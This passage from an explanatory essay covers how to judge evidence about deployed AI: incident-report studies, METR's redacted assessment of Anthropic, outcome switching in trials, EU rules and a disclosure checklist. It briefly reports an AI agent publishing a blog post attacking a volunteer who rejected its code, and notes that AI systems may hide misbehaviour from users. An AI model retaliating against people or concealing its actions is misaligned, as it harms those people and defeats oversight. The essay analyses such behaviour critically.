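The total depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. A threshold of 6 would leave 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. In the one incident that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code from a widely used software library.

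False alarms could also account for part of the total. If the AI judge wrongly accepted 0.1% of the 183,420 screened posts, about 183 of the 895 reports would be false, or a fifth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the judge to be conservative and compared its scores with those of human experts on 52 posts. Its scores agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). But even if a judge raised no false alarms on 52 clean posts, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, by the rule of three.

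In the study, monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. This is good evidence that the rise in incidents was not only due to people talking more about AI misbehaviour.

The 4.9-fold increase doesn't show that AI systems were behaving worse, because neither comparison measures how much people used them. If the use of AI agents had tripled over those months (an invented figure), incidents per use would have risen by a factor of only 1.6. People may also have become more likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong. The abstract calls this an increase in real-world incidents, but the heading of the detailed results more accurately calls it an increase in *reported* incidents.

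Public complaints are a particularly incomplete record of covert behaviour, because users can't complain about actions an AI system has successfully hidden. Even when a user notices a problem, it enters the record only if they recognise it as misbehaviour, keep the evidence and post it on the one site the researchers searched.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal a danger that trials missed, or a sudden increase that deserves investigation. Researchers can't calculate a patient's risk from these reports, because they don't know how many side effects went unreported.

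Developers can learn more from these collections of public reports than outsiders can, because they may be able to find the same events in their logs. Suppose a developer finds 30 of the reported cases in its logs, and its monitor had flagged 18 of them. The monitor's sensitivity to misbehaviour that users notice and report is then about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%. Its sensitivity to misbehaviour that nobody noticed could be much lower, and the developer would have to estimate it from random samples of its unflagged records.

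## Judging who controlled the evidence and what a report should disclose

Much of the evidence on deployed AI comes through organizations that decide what to publish. Companies choose which deployments to discuss, suppliers choose which customers to feature, and developers choose which logs to release. Only the developer can draw a random sample from its own logs, and it also decides whether anyone else sees the result. These choices can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate.

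Suppose a supplier has ten customers, whose AI assistants solve 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90% of requests (invented figures). The average is 67%. If the supplier publishes case studies of only its three best customers, the published average is 85%, and an auditor who checked all three would find every figure correct.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff carried out the assessment at the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was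 probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

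METR saw this evidence before reaching its verdict, so the redactions didn't distort its view, though they do stop other people from checking the verdict. Evidence that an evaluator never receives is a bigger problem. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the evaluation Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so outsiders can't tell whether the answer would have embarrassed the company. A developer can also refuse a test altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

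A report's wording also affects how much readers learn from it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Although this is below two, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

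METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Reasons for and against the redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gives evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because anyone worried about one company accelerating has reason not to want its methods to spread to others.

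Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity before the assessment appeared, made the opposite case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that rival companies learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents, and that scientists outside the industry can't help set standards without evidence. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, because a careful investigation and a friendly one look the same when only the verdict is published. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

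Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted assessment in November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

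Anthropic would find it hard to refuse Byrne's request on the grounds it has given, since a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, though the company could still fear a leak. Confidential disclosure would also do little for Cotra's outside scientists. Someone other than Anthropic could choose a second evaluator to read the same material and publish its own verdict, which would at least show whether another evaluator reaches the same judgement as METR.

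### What an outside reader can still conclude

The public part of METR's case rests largely on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

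| METR's conclusion | What supports it in public | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising faster | Every published estimate is above 1 | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| Progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled | Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's reading of the redacted evidence |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Interviews and informal staff polls | METR's judgement, which it calls substantially uncertain |

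A reader who gives METR's private evidence no weight can therefore still accept that benchmark progress has sped up, but not that it has doubled. This uncertainty carries over to any estimate of AI's contribution. If progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. With the same 80% share, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times the old rate if the true acceleration is 1.3, and to 2.6 times if it is 3.

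In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, and he reads the benchmark analysis as merely the argument METR was allowed to make. He may be right, since METR found the redacted material more informative. But METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have settled some disputes and started others.

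How much weight to give METR's judgement depends partly on its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR staff have social ties to AI companies, share a research centre with some of those companies' employees and have no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR took no payment for this assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

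METR's record offers some reassurance, because an evaluator that approves some reports and rejects others is more believable than one that approves everything. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. But when METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and it criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in the report. This record doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, and if companies keep inviting only the evaluators they like, the public will eventually hear only from those evaluators.

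### Outcomes that change after the plan

The owner of the evidence can also wait for the results before choosing which outcome the study was meant to test. To prevent this, medical researchers register the outcomes a trial will measure in advance, in a dated public record. If a trial meant to test whether a treatment reduces heart attacks finds that it doesn't, and is then reported as a success at lowering blood pressure, readers can see from the record that the aim changed.

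*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had fixed before their trials began. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
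| Trials with at least one primary outcome missing | 13 of 67 (19%) |
| Trials with any undeclared discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |

People usually quote the 87%, but it counts a forgotten minor outcome the same as a missing main one. The 19% is a better guide to serious problems. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes altered any trial's conclusions, but they cite a review in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials examined for this.

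Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, so Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the article declared it. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had started, and declared both.

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, reporting standards that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. A plan therefore protects readers only if somebody compares it with the results and can publish what they find. A company testing its own AI system could give a dated plan to the buyer or an outside auditor before collecting any data.

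Fixing outcomes in advance can't rescue a badly chosen outcome, and it doesn't reveal which customers were left out.

### Standards that already exist

CONSORT-AI, an extension of the same standards published in 2020, adds 14 items for clinical trials of AI. Authors have to state which version of the system they tested, how they selected its input data and handled poor-quality data, what skills its users needed, and how its output affected decisions. They also have to report any analysis of its errors and whether others can obtain the system. Nearly all of this applies just as well to AI in a claims office. But the standards are written for randomised trials, and most deployments never have one.

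The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI interventions also covers weaker study designs. Its advice on describing the model, how it is used and the alternative to it suits any deployment, but the guidance doesn't require private suppliers to publish anything.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their life. They must also report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to health or property, to the authorities. They usually have to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but the limit is ten days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

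The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to these systems from August 2, 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

A buyer needs to ask for more disclosure than the Act requires. The Act's reports go to regulators, not customers, and an ordinary customer-service chatbot usually doesn't count as high-risk. The reporting deadline also runs from the day the provider learns of an incident, so a provider that monitors badly will have less to report.

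### A one-page disclosure list

Most of what a reader needs fits on one page:

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact quantity, including for whom, on which outcome and over what period |
| Cases | How many were approached, how many started, how many were lost and why |
| Outcomes | Every outcome measured, which one was primary, and the date of the plan |
| Versions | Each model version, with its dates and its own results |
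| Human review | Who checked or corrected the output, and the results before and after |
| Misbehaviour | The definition, the number of cases, how anyone looked for them and how many the search probably missed |
| Comparison | What happened to similar work without the system, and how the groups were chosen |
| Interests and control | Who paid, who stood to gain, who could veto publication, and what they removed |

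NANDA did not mention its authors' work on AI agents, which would have left a gap in the last row. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more complete there because it disclosed the redactions and the job offer. An organisation can complete the last row even when it has to keep some evidence secret.

### Checking a 90% success claim

Suppose a supplier advertises an AI assistant with "90% of requests handled successfully". (The figures here are invented.) According to the small print, the assistant attempted 8,000 requests for five customers and closed 7,200 without passing them to a human agent. A buyer checks the claim against each item on the list.

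| Item | What the buyer learns | Count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Requests closed, out of those attempted | 7,200 of 8,000 | 90% |
| Estimand | The assistant sent another 2,000 requests straight to staff | 7,200 of 10,000 | 72% |
| Cases | Three more customers gave up their pilots, where it closed 2,400 of 6,000 requests | 9,600 of 16,000 | 60% |
| Outcomes | In 1,600 closed cases, the person came back with the same problem within 30 days | 8,000 of 16,000 | 50% |
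| Versions | The current version received half the requests and solved 4,480 | 4,480 of 8,000 | 56% |
| Human review | The supplier's staff had rewritten 800 of those answers before sending them | 3,680 of 8,000 | 46% |
| Misbehaviour | In a random check of 200 of these successes, 10 broke a rule, for example by promising a forbidden refund | About 3,500 of 8,000 | 44% |
| Comparison | The customers' old menu of automatic answers had solved 30% by the same standard | – | 14 points better |

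The figure rises when the buyer separates the versions, because the supplier's average included an older, weaker model. A buyer whose contract includes the supplier's reviewers should skip the subtraction for human review.

Some steps are less certain than others. If the supplier had no records from the three abandoned pilots, the 60% could have been as low as 45%, if the assistant closed none of their requests, or as high as 83%, if it closed all of them. The check for misbehaviour found a problem in 5% of successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 9%, so the 44% could be between about 42% and 45%. The comparison with the old menu is a simple before-and-after comparison, so some of the 14 points may have another cause.

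Knowing who controlled the evidence and who had an interest in the result helps a buyer decide what to check more closely, though not how much to discount the result. For example, if the supplier's employees decided which people had come back with "the same problem", someone independent should judge a sample of those cases again.

The advertisement supports the fairly modest conclusion that, across eight pilots, the current version working alone properly solved about 44% of requests, roughly 14 percentage points more than the menu it replaced. That may be well worth paying for. A new customer's result could be quite different, since the assistant closed 72% of requests at the five customers who finished their pilots and 40% at the three who did not.

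### Systems that change every few months

Suppliers can object that the model will have been replaced by the time anyone has fixed a plan, run a study and answered eight questions. This objection has some merit, since METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models 113 days after that date. Brinsa adds that if models help to build their successors, such a delay covers the very period when oversight would be useful.

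But most of the list takes little time to complete. A supplier already knows which customers quit, which model it was running and who paid for the study. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to check each medical trial against its plan. A supplier can also write a plan once and reuse it for each version, as long as it declares any changes.

Measuring performance takes time, so it is better to measure continuously than to start a new study after each upgrade. A company could have experts check 100 randomly chosen outputs every week. For a success rate near 44%, four weeks of checks on a new version would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Comparing four weeks of the old version with four weeks of the new one would usually reveal a change of 10 points. If each version were in use for three months, the company would have to check about 120 outputs a week to detect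 a change of 5 points.

The company can also keep a small random share of requests, say 5%, on the old process. This works as a permanent randomised trial that shows what the system adds at any time, including after each upgrade. Some customers will get worse service, so the company should leave out urgent requests and stop the trial if the gap in service becomes large.

Rolling samples are too small to catch rare, severe misbehaviour, which needs targeted searches. They also don't help with outcomes that appear slowly. If a benefit takes two years to appear and a version lasts three months, nobody will measure that version's benefit. An evaluator can instead measure the benefit of the supplier's service as a whole, including upgrades, and use faster measures to decide whether each new version is safe to introduce.
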